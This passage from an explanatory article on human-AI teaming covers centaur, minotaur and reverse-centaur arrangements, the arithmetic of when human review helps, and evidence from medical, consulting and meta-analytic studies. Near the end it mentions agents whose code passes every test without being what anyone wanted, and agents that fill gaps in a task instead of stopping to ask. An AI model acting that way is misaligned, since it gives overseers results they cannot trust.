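6. Minotaurs will defeat centaurs, so armies will have a strong incentive to switch.

The argument depends largely on the contrast between capable software and clumsy robots, which explains why people would remain in these units. This contrast applies mainly to fighting on land and to maintenance at sea. Sparrow himself expects robots to fight wars in space and sees a limited future for crewed fighter aircraft. Better robots would remove the need for human bodies on land too, though Sparrow and Henschke warn that the software needed for such robots might also make AI better at command.

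The warehouse is a weaker precedent because Amazon controls the building and the shelf layout, and nobody inside is trying to deceive the software. Sparrow and Henschke concede part of this when they discuss an AI general, which they consider not yet feasible. AI does well in wargames because it can play them over and over, but simulations still represent real weapons, units and terrain poorly. The claim that minotaurs would win battles and save lives is a forecast, and the duty to use them depends on that forecast being right.

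Sparrow and Henschke argue that, because of automation bias, a team is already a minotaur if the person in the loop is unlikely ever to overrule the machine. They suspect that this is true of Scharre's own example, the anti-rocket gun. But an operator may always agree with the computer because the computer is always right. Whether the operator was simply deferring to it would become clear only if it made a mistake, such as tracking a friendly helicopter. An operator who would notice the mistake and overrule the computer is still in charge, even if the computer never makes one.

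The label also depends on who is counted as part of the team. A squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but if the team includes the human officer who commands that AI, it looks like a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke make this point, and argue that it still matters to the soldiers in the squad that a machine is sending them into danger.

Sparrow and Henschke do not think the ethical questions are easy to answer. Immanuel Kant held that people should never be treated merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect. On another view, people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power. Yet human officers also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, so neither objection clearly applies only to machines. In a podcast interview, Sparrow and Henschke add that an AI can produce a reason for an order but does not stand behind its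 words as a person does. They also argue that anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to send its own side's troops into battle will struggle to explain why a machine may choose which enemies to kill.

### Scharre's answer

Scharre and Sparrow discussed the argument in *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast episode. Scharre called the minotaur a compelling image and accepted much of the reasoning behind it. He agreed that machines were bad at emptying a wastepaper basket and increasingly good at office work, and he described strategy games as tests of command in which AI had sometimes beaten the best people. He also gave up the chess analogy in its original form, saying that the human no longer adds any value in chess. He mentioned instead Garry Kasparov's idea of a shepherd, who picks the right AI system for each job rather than pairing with just one.

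He disagreed that the outcome is fixed. "We do have choices about how we use the technology," he said. For some tasks, such as driving, he thought society might use whichever performs better, the person or the machine. For others, he wanted to ask whether a person should decide even when a machine could, because the decision needs human judgement for moral reasons. He saw a world of minotaurs as a warning of what to avoid.

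Sparrow replied that competition limits those choices. If an enemy commits fully to AI command and it works, an army that objects on moral grounds may lose. Scharre recognised the problem, noting that a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist, whereas a firm that misuses a technology only goes out of business. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that AI would take on more of the thinking in war, and that over several decades its speed might exceed what people can manage. The two men make similar forecasts but disagree about how free governments will be to refuse, which depends on whether rivals can agree on limits and check that they are kept.

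### The reverse centaur

"Reverse centaur" describes a similar reversal at work, but as a criticism. Spyridon Samothrakis used the term in 2021, and the writer Cory Doctorow has since made it widely known. According to the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, Doctorow asks in his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, whom a technology serves and who ends up serving it. He argues that AI is turning people into reverse centaurs by pushing them to work at an inhuman pace, like an Amazon warehouse worker who struggles to take a toilet break while under pressure from the system to scan faster.

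Sparrow and Henschke use the same warehouses as their example of a minotaur, so the two terms overlap. "Minotaur" emphasizes who gives the orders, while "reverse centaur" emphasizes who gains. Sparrow and Henschke think a minotaur arrangement might sometimes be justified. "Reverse centaur" also covers a single worker on a machine's schedule, without a team or chain of command. In both cases "the machine" is shorthand, because Amazon's managers chose the software and the targets it enforces.

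Doctorow's radiologist is harder to classify than the warehouse worker, because she is highly trained and does not take instructions from a device. If a hospital has her read each scan before showing her a program's reading, she can look again wherever the two differ. She is then a centaur, who works more slowly but may catch more tumours. If the hospital instead has the program read first and expects her to confirm several times as many scans a day, she works at a pace that suits the program and is a reverse centaur. The newsletter makes the general point that a centaur and a reverse centaur can use identical technology.

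The newsletter also cites a Melbourne study in which the number of image slices radiologists looked at each month rose by 399% between 2009 and 2022, and attributes almost all the rise to automation. That figure is weak support for Doctorow because it counts images rather than patients, and a scanner that takes thinner slices would increase it even if no AI helped read them.

The radiologist example also raises a second complaint, about blame. The economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement that absorbs responsibility an "accountability sink", by analogy with a heat sink. If the program misses a tumour and the radiologist has signed the report, she answers for the error, though she may have had only a few seconds to look at the scan. Her signature then does more to protect the hospital than to check the program's work. One medical study, quoted in the newsletter, warned that clinicians might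 become "a tool to absorb liability" while losing their say in the decision.

Being rushed by software and being blamed for its decisions are separate problems. A warehouse worker may be driven hard by software without being held responsible for its plans. A radiologist may have all the time she wants and still serve as an accountability sink, if the hospital follows the program whenever the two disagree. Her situation is easy to miss when looking only at how fast people work, but comparing who can stop the work with who answers for the result reveals it.

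### The four words compared

The six questions make it easier to see where the four arrangements differ. The answers below describe typical cases.

| Question | Centaur | Cyborg | Reverse centaur | Minotaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The person | The person, often revising it with the AI | The employer | Human superiors for the mission, the AI for each task |
| Who plans? | The person, with advice | Both | The machine | The AI |
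| Who acts? | Either, as the person decides | Both, in turn | The person, at the machine's pace | Mostly people |
| Who checks? | The person | Both, as they go | The machine checks the worker, or the person checks the machine in a hurry | Mostly the AI |
| Who can stop the work? | The person | The person | The employer | A commander above the team |
| Who answers for the result? | The person | The person | Often the worker, who controls little of it | Probably someone higher in the chain of command |

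The cyborg and centaur columns differ on the goal, planning, acting and checking, but agree on who can stop the work and who answers for it. A cyborg has the same authority as a centaur but is more exposed to error, because the AI takes part in the checking. In the reverse centaur column, the person who answers for the result may have had no part in setting the goal or planning the work, and cannot stop it. The minotaur column similarly separates responsibility from control. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to a human higher up, which would give grieving parents someone to blame without showing that this person made the decision.

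### Five positions and the drift between them

Fixed labels work badly when control shifts during a piece of work. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, arranges the possibilities in order of how much the AI leads. He applies his five positions to a single decision or task, never to a whole organisation:

- Pure Human: people keep AI out because it would make the decision worse, as when a doctor discusses irreversible treatment with a cancer patient.
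- Centaur: a human frames the problem, directs the work and has final authority, and the AI contributes analysis and options.
- Co-equal: the human and the AI can each change the direction of the work.
- Minotaur: the AI drives the work, and humans handle exceptions or hold a formal power to override it.
- Pure AI: people stay out because they would make the result worse, as in financial trading at speeds no human can match.

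Jadad's definition of a minotaur is broader than the military one. It includes a hospital where software sets the order of patients, which clinicians can only occasionally change, even though the software doesn't command anyone.

The co-equal position is the most useful addition because it comes with a test. The AI and the human must each be able to change how the problem is framed or what counts as evidence. An AI can have a great deal of influence without being able to redirect the work in this way. Jadad does not mean that the two have equal legal authority or moral standing. Suppose the engineer asks an agent to plan 40 changes to the billing program, and the agent replies that the real fault is in how the firm stores customer addresses. She is a centaur if she only ever treats such replies as suggestions within her own plan, but the project is co-equal if it regularly changes course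 because of both the agent's replies and her objections.

Jadad's main concern is that a team may begin as a centaur and drift towards a minotaur as the AI improves and people challenge it less, while job titles, committees and signatures stay the same. He observes that organisations in high-liability work sometimes hide an AI-led process behind a human sign-off, which is also Doctorow's complaint.

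Jadad defines Pure Human and Pure AI, the two ends of the spectrum, by what would happen if the missing party joined in, which combines a description of who does the work with a judgment about who should. As a result, the scale has no place for a firm that carelessly leaves an agent unsupervised when a person would have improved the result. The scheme is also untested and rests on a quick review of the literature. Jadad acknowledges that the five positions may make no consistent difference to performance once task difficulty and stakes are taken into account.

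### Software that calls people as tools

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added the user to the tools that an AI agent can call on. The system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, broke a job into parts and decided which parts needed a human. It called on the user when they could do something the AI could not, had knowledge it lacked, or had to authorise a step. Before the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about their abilities, knowledge and limits. The system used their answers to decide what to ask them for.

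In the experiment, 16 people planned trips and another 16 outlined stories. Each person did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one with this system and one with an ordinary assistant that had the same model and tools but let the person lead.

| Measure | Human as tool | Person leads |
|---|---|---|
| Trip-planning accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
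| Story win rate, judged by 20 people | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Mental effort, story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Mental effort also fell in trip planning, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants said the ordinary assistant was more of a burden to manage because they had to keep writing prompts and checking answers.

This is the group that was missing from the BCG experiment, in which the AI chooses the task and the person carries it out. It is a reverse centaur or a minotaur if the test is who plans the work, but neither if the test is who benefits, because participants were planning a trip to their own preferences or writing a story they felt was theirs. Tang and colleagues insist that "tool" refers only to how the system coordinates work and does not reduce anyone's authority or responsibility. That is believable for someone planning a holiday, but if an employer used the same software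 to call on its staff all day, they would have far less freedom to ignore it.

Even some of these participants felt "carried along" by the system's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to make the user's control clearer. It is also uncertain how much the AI's leadership mattered, because the system asked about preferences at the right moments. An assistant that asked equally good questions while the person led might have done as well.

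### The reviewer who approves everything

The manager who reads an agent's summaries of 40 billing changes and approves all of them is nominally a centaur, since no change happens without him. Candelon and colleagues would probably call him a self-automator, because he has handed over the work and accepts what comes back. Sparrow and Henschke consider a person who will never overrule the machine to be part of a minotaur. If the manager's employer gives him two minutes per change and will hold him responsible for any wrong invoice, he fits Doctorow's description of a reverse centaur.

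These descriptions point to different remedies. A manager who has become lazy needs to work differently, one who lacks the time needs fewer changes to review, and one who cannot read the code needs a colleague who can. It is also possible that nothing is wrong and all 40 changes were good. The firm cannot tell which case applies from his approval record alone. Jadad advises testing whether people in his position can still challenge the AI. The firm could do that by asking the manager what would have made him reject a change and whether he had the information to notice it.

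### Is an AI a teammate?

All four terms describe a person and a machine combined into a single body or team, a starting point that some researchers reject. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that computers, however capable, are tools rather than teammates or partners, and that the people who design and use them are responsible for what they do. He says that talk of teammates blurs that responsibility and encourages designers to imitate people when they could build on what computers do differently.

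Some evidence suggests that the wording matters. Emma Wiles of Boston University found that people caught 18% fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" than in work attributed to a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, report her finding but defend the word "teammate". They think that agents which take on tasks, coordinate work and respond to feedback function more like colleagues, and they cite a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives said they saw such AI more as a coworker than as a tool. They see Wiles's result as a reason to supervise AI teammates properly, with clear standards and a human who remains accountable.

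A field experiment gives the word some further support. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more positive emotions when they worked with AI, and they suggest that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a human teammate. This does not contradict Shneiderman, whose objection is about responsibility. People who enjoy working with an agent as they would with a colleague may be less likely to check its work because of that enjoyment.

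Ferrazzi and Smith also describe four other ways in which people think of an agent: as a tool, an intern, a service provider or an expert. One agent may fit several of these in a day, and each view leads to a different mistake. People tend not to question an agent they see as an expert, and they waste time correcting one they see as an intern when it no longer needs correction. Ferrazzi and Smith admit that calling an agent a teammate does not settle how much authority it should have or how closely people should supervise it. They therefore want firms to write down what each agent may decide, when it may act alone and how people will review its work. A firm could do all of that while calling the agent a tool, and Wiles's evidence suggests that its staff might then catch more of the agent's errors.

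## When a human and an AI together beat either alone

Firms often keep a person in charge of an AI because they hope for complementarity, or synergy, meaning that the pair does better than either would alone. Augmentation is easier to achieve because the pair only has to do better than the person alone. A weak chess player with a strong engine plays far better than without it, but may still lose games that the engine would have won alone.

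### The override condition

Suppose an AI answers a long list of questions that each have one right answer, and a person reviews every answer. Three numbers determine how the pair does:

- *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right.
- *w* is the share of the AI's right answers that the person wrongly overrides.
- *r* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones.

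The final answer is right if the AI was right and the person left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person fixed it. The pair's accuracy is therefore

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r.

Subtracting *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves (1 − a)r − aw, which is the share of answers the person fixes minus the share the person spoils. The person improves on the AI only if this difference is positive, which means

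r/w > a/(1 − a).

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to fix an incorrect answer than to make a correct one wrong. The right side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each incorrect one.

A reviewer who fixes half of the AI's errors (r = 0.5) and spoils one in 20 of its right answers (w = 0.05) improves on an AI that is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the reviewer fixes 50 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, which raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer fixes five of the ten errors but spoils about 50 of the 990 right answers, which lowers accuracy from 99% to 94.55%. This reviewer stops helping once the AI gives ten right answers for each wrong one (r/w = 10), an accuracy of about 91%. To improve on the 99% AI while still catching half its errors, the reviewer would have to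 spoil fewer than about one in 200 right answers.

In practice, *w* and *r* change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers *r*. The reviewer may also trust the AI more and override it less often, which lowers both. A reviewer who approves everything has *w* and *r* of zero, and so has no effect on accuracy.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the billing migration, rejecting a good change might take up an hour of an engineer's time, while missing a faulty one sends wrong invoices to customers. If a missed fault is *c* times as bad as a wrong rejection, review is worthwhile when c × r/w > a/(1 − a). For the reviewer with a ratio of 10 and the AI that is right 99% of the time, review is worthwhile if a missed fault is at least about ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, which is quite possible with invoices.

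Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the person alone. The same algebra applies with the roles swapped, so the AI has to correct the person's wrong judgements often enough to make up for the right ones it leads the person to abandon.

### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result for yes-or-no questions. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. The pair then does better than either alone if and only if the person is right in most of the disagreements decided in the person's favour, and the AI is right in most of those decided in its favour. The person's part is to spot what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may be good at predicting who will go to the cinema tonight, but it does not take into account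 that one of them has just broken a leg.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and made a final decision. Their published counts are detailed enough to calculate *w* and *r* for each study.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | w | r | r/w | a/(1 − a) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
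| Heart traces | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| Bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 0.80 |

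Clinicians and the AI together beat either alone only in the last three studies, where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The clinicians in these failures seem to have listened to the AI too little. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest otherwise. Radiologists reading knee scans kept their first answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Clinicians in the other three failures also usually kept their first answer, right or wrong. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made them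 more stubborn.

All four failures involved a simulated AI, and the best result, for spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images. Asking for the human diagnosis first does keep it independent of the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that research teams decide when to collect separate judgements before people and AI communicate, and warns that an AI may add little independent information.

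### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known experiment on office work took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Organization Science* as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They first measured how well 758 consultants did unaided on tasks similar to those in the experiment. They then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Senior staff at the firm had designed the tasks to resemble ordinary consulting work.

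On 18 tasks within GPT-4's competence, consultants with the AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced significantly better answers than consultants without it. On one complex management problem chosen to lie outside its competence, consultants with the AI were 19% less likely than the others to answer correctly.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side. The consultants relied on GPT-4 too much where it was weak, even though they were working in their own field. Habitually accepting the AI's answers keeps both *w* and *r* low, which helps where the AI is usually right and hurts where it is often wrong. Someone who cannot tell which kind of task they are doing will carry the habit from one to the other.

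The experiment can show augmentation but not complementarity, because it did not measure how well GPT-4 did alone. If GPT-4 could have done the 18 tasks equally well unaided, the consultants did not improve the answers. The results also come from a 2023 model. A current model may easily do a task that GPT-4 failed, so the frontier the researchers mapped is out of date, although people may still find it hard to tell where a new model will fail.

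### Deciding and creating

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

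Pairs beat people alone by 0.64, a clear case of augmentation. Against the better of the two alone, they usually did worse:

| Type of experiment | Pair minus the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was larger than chance would explain. The gain for creation tasks was not clearly above zero, because it came from only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that making a picture or a document requires both ideas, which people supply, and routine filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three of the 106 experiments gave them separate parts of the task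 from the start.

One set of experiments shows why the person's own ability matters. It used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, whereas with hotel reviews they introduced more errors than they corrected.

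Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The medical studies fit this explanation. Part of the overall loss may come from how researchers calculate it, because choosing the better of two measured scores favours whichever party was lucky. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone.

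### Newer results with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was older kinds that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The two analyses share hardly any studies, so the second is largely independent evidence of the same pattern.

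The evidence on complementarity is much thinner than the total suggests. Most researchers never tested the AI alone, and the −0.35 figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which can take a year or more to appear, so many results are probably for models that firms have since replaced. If newer models do better alone, people will find it harder to improve on them.

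Pairs came closer to complementarity when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This supports, but does not prove, the 2024 suggestion that dividing the work helps. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Automated reading can introduce its own errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check a separate 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later inclusion decisions, and found no wrong figures among those it checked. These checks are small, and models from different companies may miss the same errors.

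People and language models can do better together than either does alone, even if the average effect of combining them is negative. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested this in a stock-management experiment where a conventional optimisation algorithm made the first recommendation. The recommendation went to a person, to a language model, or to a model that then passed its own proposal to a person. Averaged over three scenarios, the arrangement with both model and person scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the other two (0.484), and the researchers calculated that a gain this large was very unlikely to arise by chance. Every arrangement faced the same demand and deliveries, so the comparison is fair. The gain is an average across participants, though, so some of them may have made the model's proposals worse.

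### Learning when to override

People can learn where an AI tends to fail only if they find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn. Complementarity was somewhat higher in experiments that gave participants feedback on the correct outcome. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they did not.

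This result comes from comparing existing experiments, so something other than feedback may explain it. It is still plausible, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer misleads anyone who never learns that the answer was wrong. It also matches the account of the amateur chess players who won in 2005 partly because they knew their engines' weaknesses. Outside a laboratory, feedback is often slow. An engineer may approve a faulty billing change in March and learn of the fault only when a customer complains in June.

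Another approach is to have the person review fewer answers. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, Michelle Vaccaro suggests letting a well-calibrated AI handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. (An AI is well calibrated if, among answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right.)

Suppose the AI that is right 99% of the time marks 50 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and eight of its ten errors are among them. The reviewer with a ratio of 10 checks only those 50 answers, of which 42 are right and eight are wrong. He fixes four and spoils about two, which raises accuracy from 99% to about 99.2%. If he had reviewed all 1,000, accuracy would have fallen to 94.55%.

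The calculation assumes that he is as good on doubtful cases as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic, and that the AI can recognise most of its own errors. Two mistakes that the AI makes confidently still pass unreviewed.

### Compute and human minutes

Achieving complementarity takes human time, which a comparison of accuracy leaves out. In the first example, where the AI was right 90% of the time, the reviewer increased the number of right answers by five in 1,000. At two minutes per answer, reviewing all 1,000 would take him 2,000 minutes, or nearly seven hours for each additional right answer.

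The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleague Andreas Haupt have proposed a way to measure this trade-off. Most AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, have the model work alone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes an alternative called a centaur evaluation, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The designers specify who takes part, what each side can see and do, and how to score the result. They can then summarise the performance of a team that uses model *i* as

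Y = fᵢ(K, L).

Here *Y* is the team's score, *K* is the amount of computing the model may use, in tokens (units of text), and *L* is the minutes of human time. Economists use the same kind of function to relate a factory's output to its capital and labour. The AI alone scores f(K, 0), the person alone scores f(0, L), and complementarity means that f(K, L) is higher than both. The function also gives how much the score changes with one more minute of human time, written ∂f/∂L, or one more token, ∂f/∂K.

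A firm could use these figures to decide whether to spend its next dollar on an engineer's time or on more computing, for instance to have the AI attempt each problem several times. It could also see where human time does harm, as in the example with the 99% AI, where each minute of unselective review lowers the score.

Haupt argues that developers improve whatever they measure. If they test models only on doing human tasks without human help, they will build models that replace people, and society will end up with automation it did not need. The argument is reasonable, but a centaur evaluation, which tests humans and AI working together, would not necessarily favour people. If it repeatedly showed that extra human time added nothing, that would be a strong case for leaving people out.

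Such tests are rare because human trials are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly, and many machine-learning teams have little experience running them. A model may be out of date by the time a trial ends. The function also treats all minutes as equal, though a minute from the engineer who wrote the billing program is more useful than one from a newcomer, and ten one-minute interruptions disrupt her work more than one ten-minute review. The designers can control for skill by specifying who takes part, but the result then applies only to people like the participants. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so it is not yet clear whether the results would change anyone's choice of model.

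### How long will the centaur phase in software last?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineering was in a "centaur phase". According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, he expects it to be "very brief", perhaps a few years, before AI systems can outpace even the best teams led by people. The forecast relies on the precedent of chess and on the claims that software is now in a similar phase and that agents will soon improve enough to end it.

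The precedent is sound, because engines did eventually stop needing human help. The writer Gwern had cited it in a 2018 Reddit comment, which avturchin (2018) copied to the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern put the centaur era at barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. He thought it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the person became a "net liability", and he called it irresponsible to use centaurs to reassure people about their jobs.

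Marmorstein (2026), in *Software's Centaur Era*, says instead that the centaur era in chess lasted decades. The records fit either description, because the era's length ranges from nine to about 22 years depending on how long players had to think, so no single number from chess can be applied to software.

A commenter called norswap replied to Gwern that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to human work in general. Gwern answered that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess when it suited them. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it does not answer norswap's objection. If chess is a poor guide to other work, it cannot be used to predict how long a centaur phase would last there.

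Software differs from chess in the way norswap described. A chess engine has access to the whole board and an exact definition of a win. An agent working on the billing program may not have been told that the firm promised one large customer different terms, and its code can pass every test without being what anyone wanted. People who have such information can correct an agent that writes better code than they do. This advantage lasts only while the agent lacks the information, and firms have good reason to give agents more of it.

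Marmorstein also denies that the phase has begun. He defines a centaur era as starting when the machine alone beats the best person, as Deep Blue did, and ending when the person no longer adds anything. He wrote in May 2026 that coding agents left alone with a firm's plans for a product would soon break the product, whereas a first-rate engineer could be trusted to keep improving it. Amodei uses the phrase more broadly, requiring only that the pair do better than either alone. The two can therefore agree that an engineer with an agent beats an agent alone, but disagree about whether this is a centaur phase. Marmorstein offers no measurements, and what he observed in May may not be true of later models.

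Whether human review of agents will soon stop being useful depends on how fast the agents' error rates fall. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on a fixed task and halves its error rate every year. A reviewer with a ratio of 10 stops being useful within about two months. A reviewer with a ratio of 100, who is ten times better at telling good answers from bad, remains useful for a little over three years. At that rate of improvement, even a reviewer with much better judgement soon stops helping on a fixed task, and Amodei's timeline of a few years would be realistic.

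But software, unlike chess, does not have a fixed task. When an agent becomes reliable at single changes, a firm can ask it for a whole migration, and later for a new product. Its accuracy on these larger jobs may again be low enough for a person to help. A centaur phase could therefore end for one kind of programming after another while people still contribute to the most ambitious projects. Relatedly, Marmorstein describes reliable independent progress on long projects as the core of an engineer's economic value, and as something models were only starting to achieve.

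The design of agents also affects how much people can contribute. Unger and Narayanan argue that nothing in AI technology makes full automation inevitable. They imagine coding agents that produce finished programs in machine code instead of source code that engineers can read. These agents might be just as capable, but engineers would have no practical way to correct them. Unger and Narayanan want agents in other professions to show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, and to respond fast enough for people to steer them as they work. This could raise *r* and prolong the centaur phase, but not indefinitely, since *r* would have to exceed 999 for an AI that was right 999 times in 1,000.

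Marmorstein concludes that there will always be room for people in software as long as mixed teams are more effective than agents alone. This holds only if what people contribute is worth what they cost. A firm may drop an engineer who still improves the product slightly if spending her salary on computing would improve it more. Even if there is still room for some people, there may not be room for as many as now.

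Amodei's forecast is convincing for well-defined programming tasks with reliable tests, but much less convincing for software engineering as a whole. His company sells coding agents, which is a reason to want independent evidence for his timing. Axios reports that Anthropic found nearly half of agent activity is in software engineering, but that measures how much people use agents, not whether the agents would do better without people.

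### Choosing the goal and answering for the result

The override condition assumes that someone has decided what a right answer is. When J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, he gave that job to people. Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that people were to set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider also hoped that computers would help people formulate problems, so he left room for them to influence the goal.

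Being good at suggesting goals does not give an AI the authority to choose one. For example, the head of billing might have to decide whether to refund or credit customers who have overpaid by a few cents. An agent could set out the costs of each option and recommend one, perhaps with better arguments than any of her staff. But its accuracy on this question can't be measured until the firm has decided how much it cares about cost compared with goodwill.

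Marmorstein opens his essay with a satirical version of the problem. In 2030, his narrator tells an agent to keep making money with his bank account. The narrator considers directing the agent towards a problem he finds important, but decides not to because any human input would lower his expected return. If the score is money, the formula would count his interference as an error in *w*. But money is the wrong score if he cares about the problem for its own sake, and the formula cannot correct that.

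Researchers' tests can also leave out much of a job. Jesse McCrosky, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, points out that radiologists not only read images but also advise doctors on which scans to order, explain results to patients and investigate scans that make no sense. Even if a program reads images better than a radiologist, a hospital may still need her, though perhaps for fewer hours of reading.

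Responsibility is also separate from accuracy. With the AI that is right 99% of the time, removing the reviewer who checks everything cuts the errors in 1,000 answers from about 55 to 10. Someone still has to answer for those ten, and the firm could make the manager who decided to run the AI without review responsible for them, without requiring anyone to override individual answers.

In some work, law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation can then be the appropriate test, since the AI alone is not an option and the pair only has to do better than the person. A hospital in this position might reasonably keep a doctor in charge even though the program alone would make fewer mistakes. It would accept some additional errors so that a doctor decides and can answer to the patient. The override condition gives an estimate of how many additional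 errors that would be.

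## Commander and executor: one sets the goal, the other carries it out

In the override condition, a person reviews every answer an AI gives. But a long task may not produce separate answers to review. For example, the head of billing asks for a new billing program and gets it two weeks later. Unger and Narayanan call this delegation. An officer's order to take a bridge by morning works the same way.

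"Commander and executor" is a descriptive label for a family of human-AI arrangements, not an established theory. One party sets the goal and the limits, and the other plans the details and carries them out. The commander decides at the start, judges at the end, and in between sees results rather than steps, whereas the person in a centaur directs the work throughout and can accept or reject each move. Either party can be the human. With most AI agents, a person gives the orders, and when an AI gives them instead, the arrangement is called a minotaur.

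### Three ways to give an order

Suppose that halfway through the billing migration, the agent finds 300 old accounts whose owners pay in Canadian dollars. The new format has no field for currency, and nobody remembered these accounts when planning the work. The agent's next step depends on the kind of order it was given.

One kind is a full specification. *The Executor Model*, a chapter of an online book for people who build software with agents, recommends that a person write down the objective, the scope, the constraints, the available tools, the tests for success and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent chooses only how to meet the specification, and a person then checks the result against it. If the specification caused a wrong result, the person corrects it and runs the work again, because repairing the output by hand would leave the error in the specification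 for next time. The chapter states the approach clearly, but it is a practitioner's advice, not research.

If a stopping condition covers any record that doesn't fit the new format, the agent stops at the Canadian accounts and asks. Otherwise it may convert them as instructed, and a customer who owes 100 Canadian dollars gets a bill for 100 US dollars. *The Executor Model* warns that, unlike good new employees, agents do not reliably ask questions or object to a badly written task, and instead fill gaps with whatever seems most plausible. The stopping conditions therefore deserve the most care, because they can cover cases the writer never thought of.

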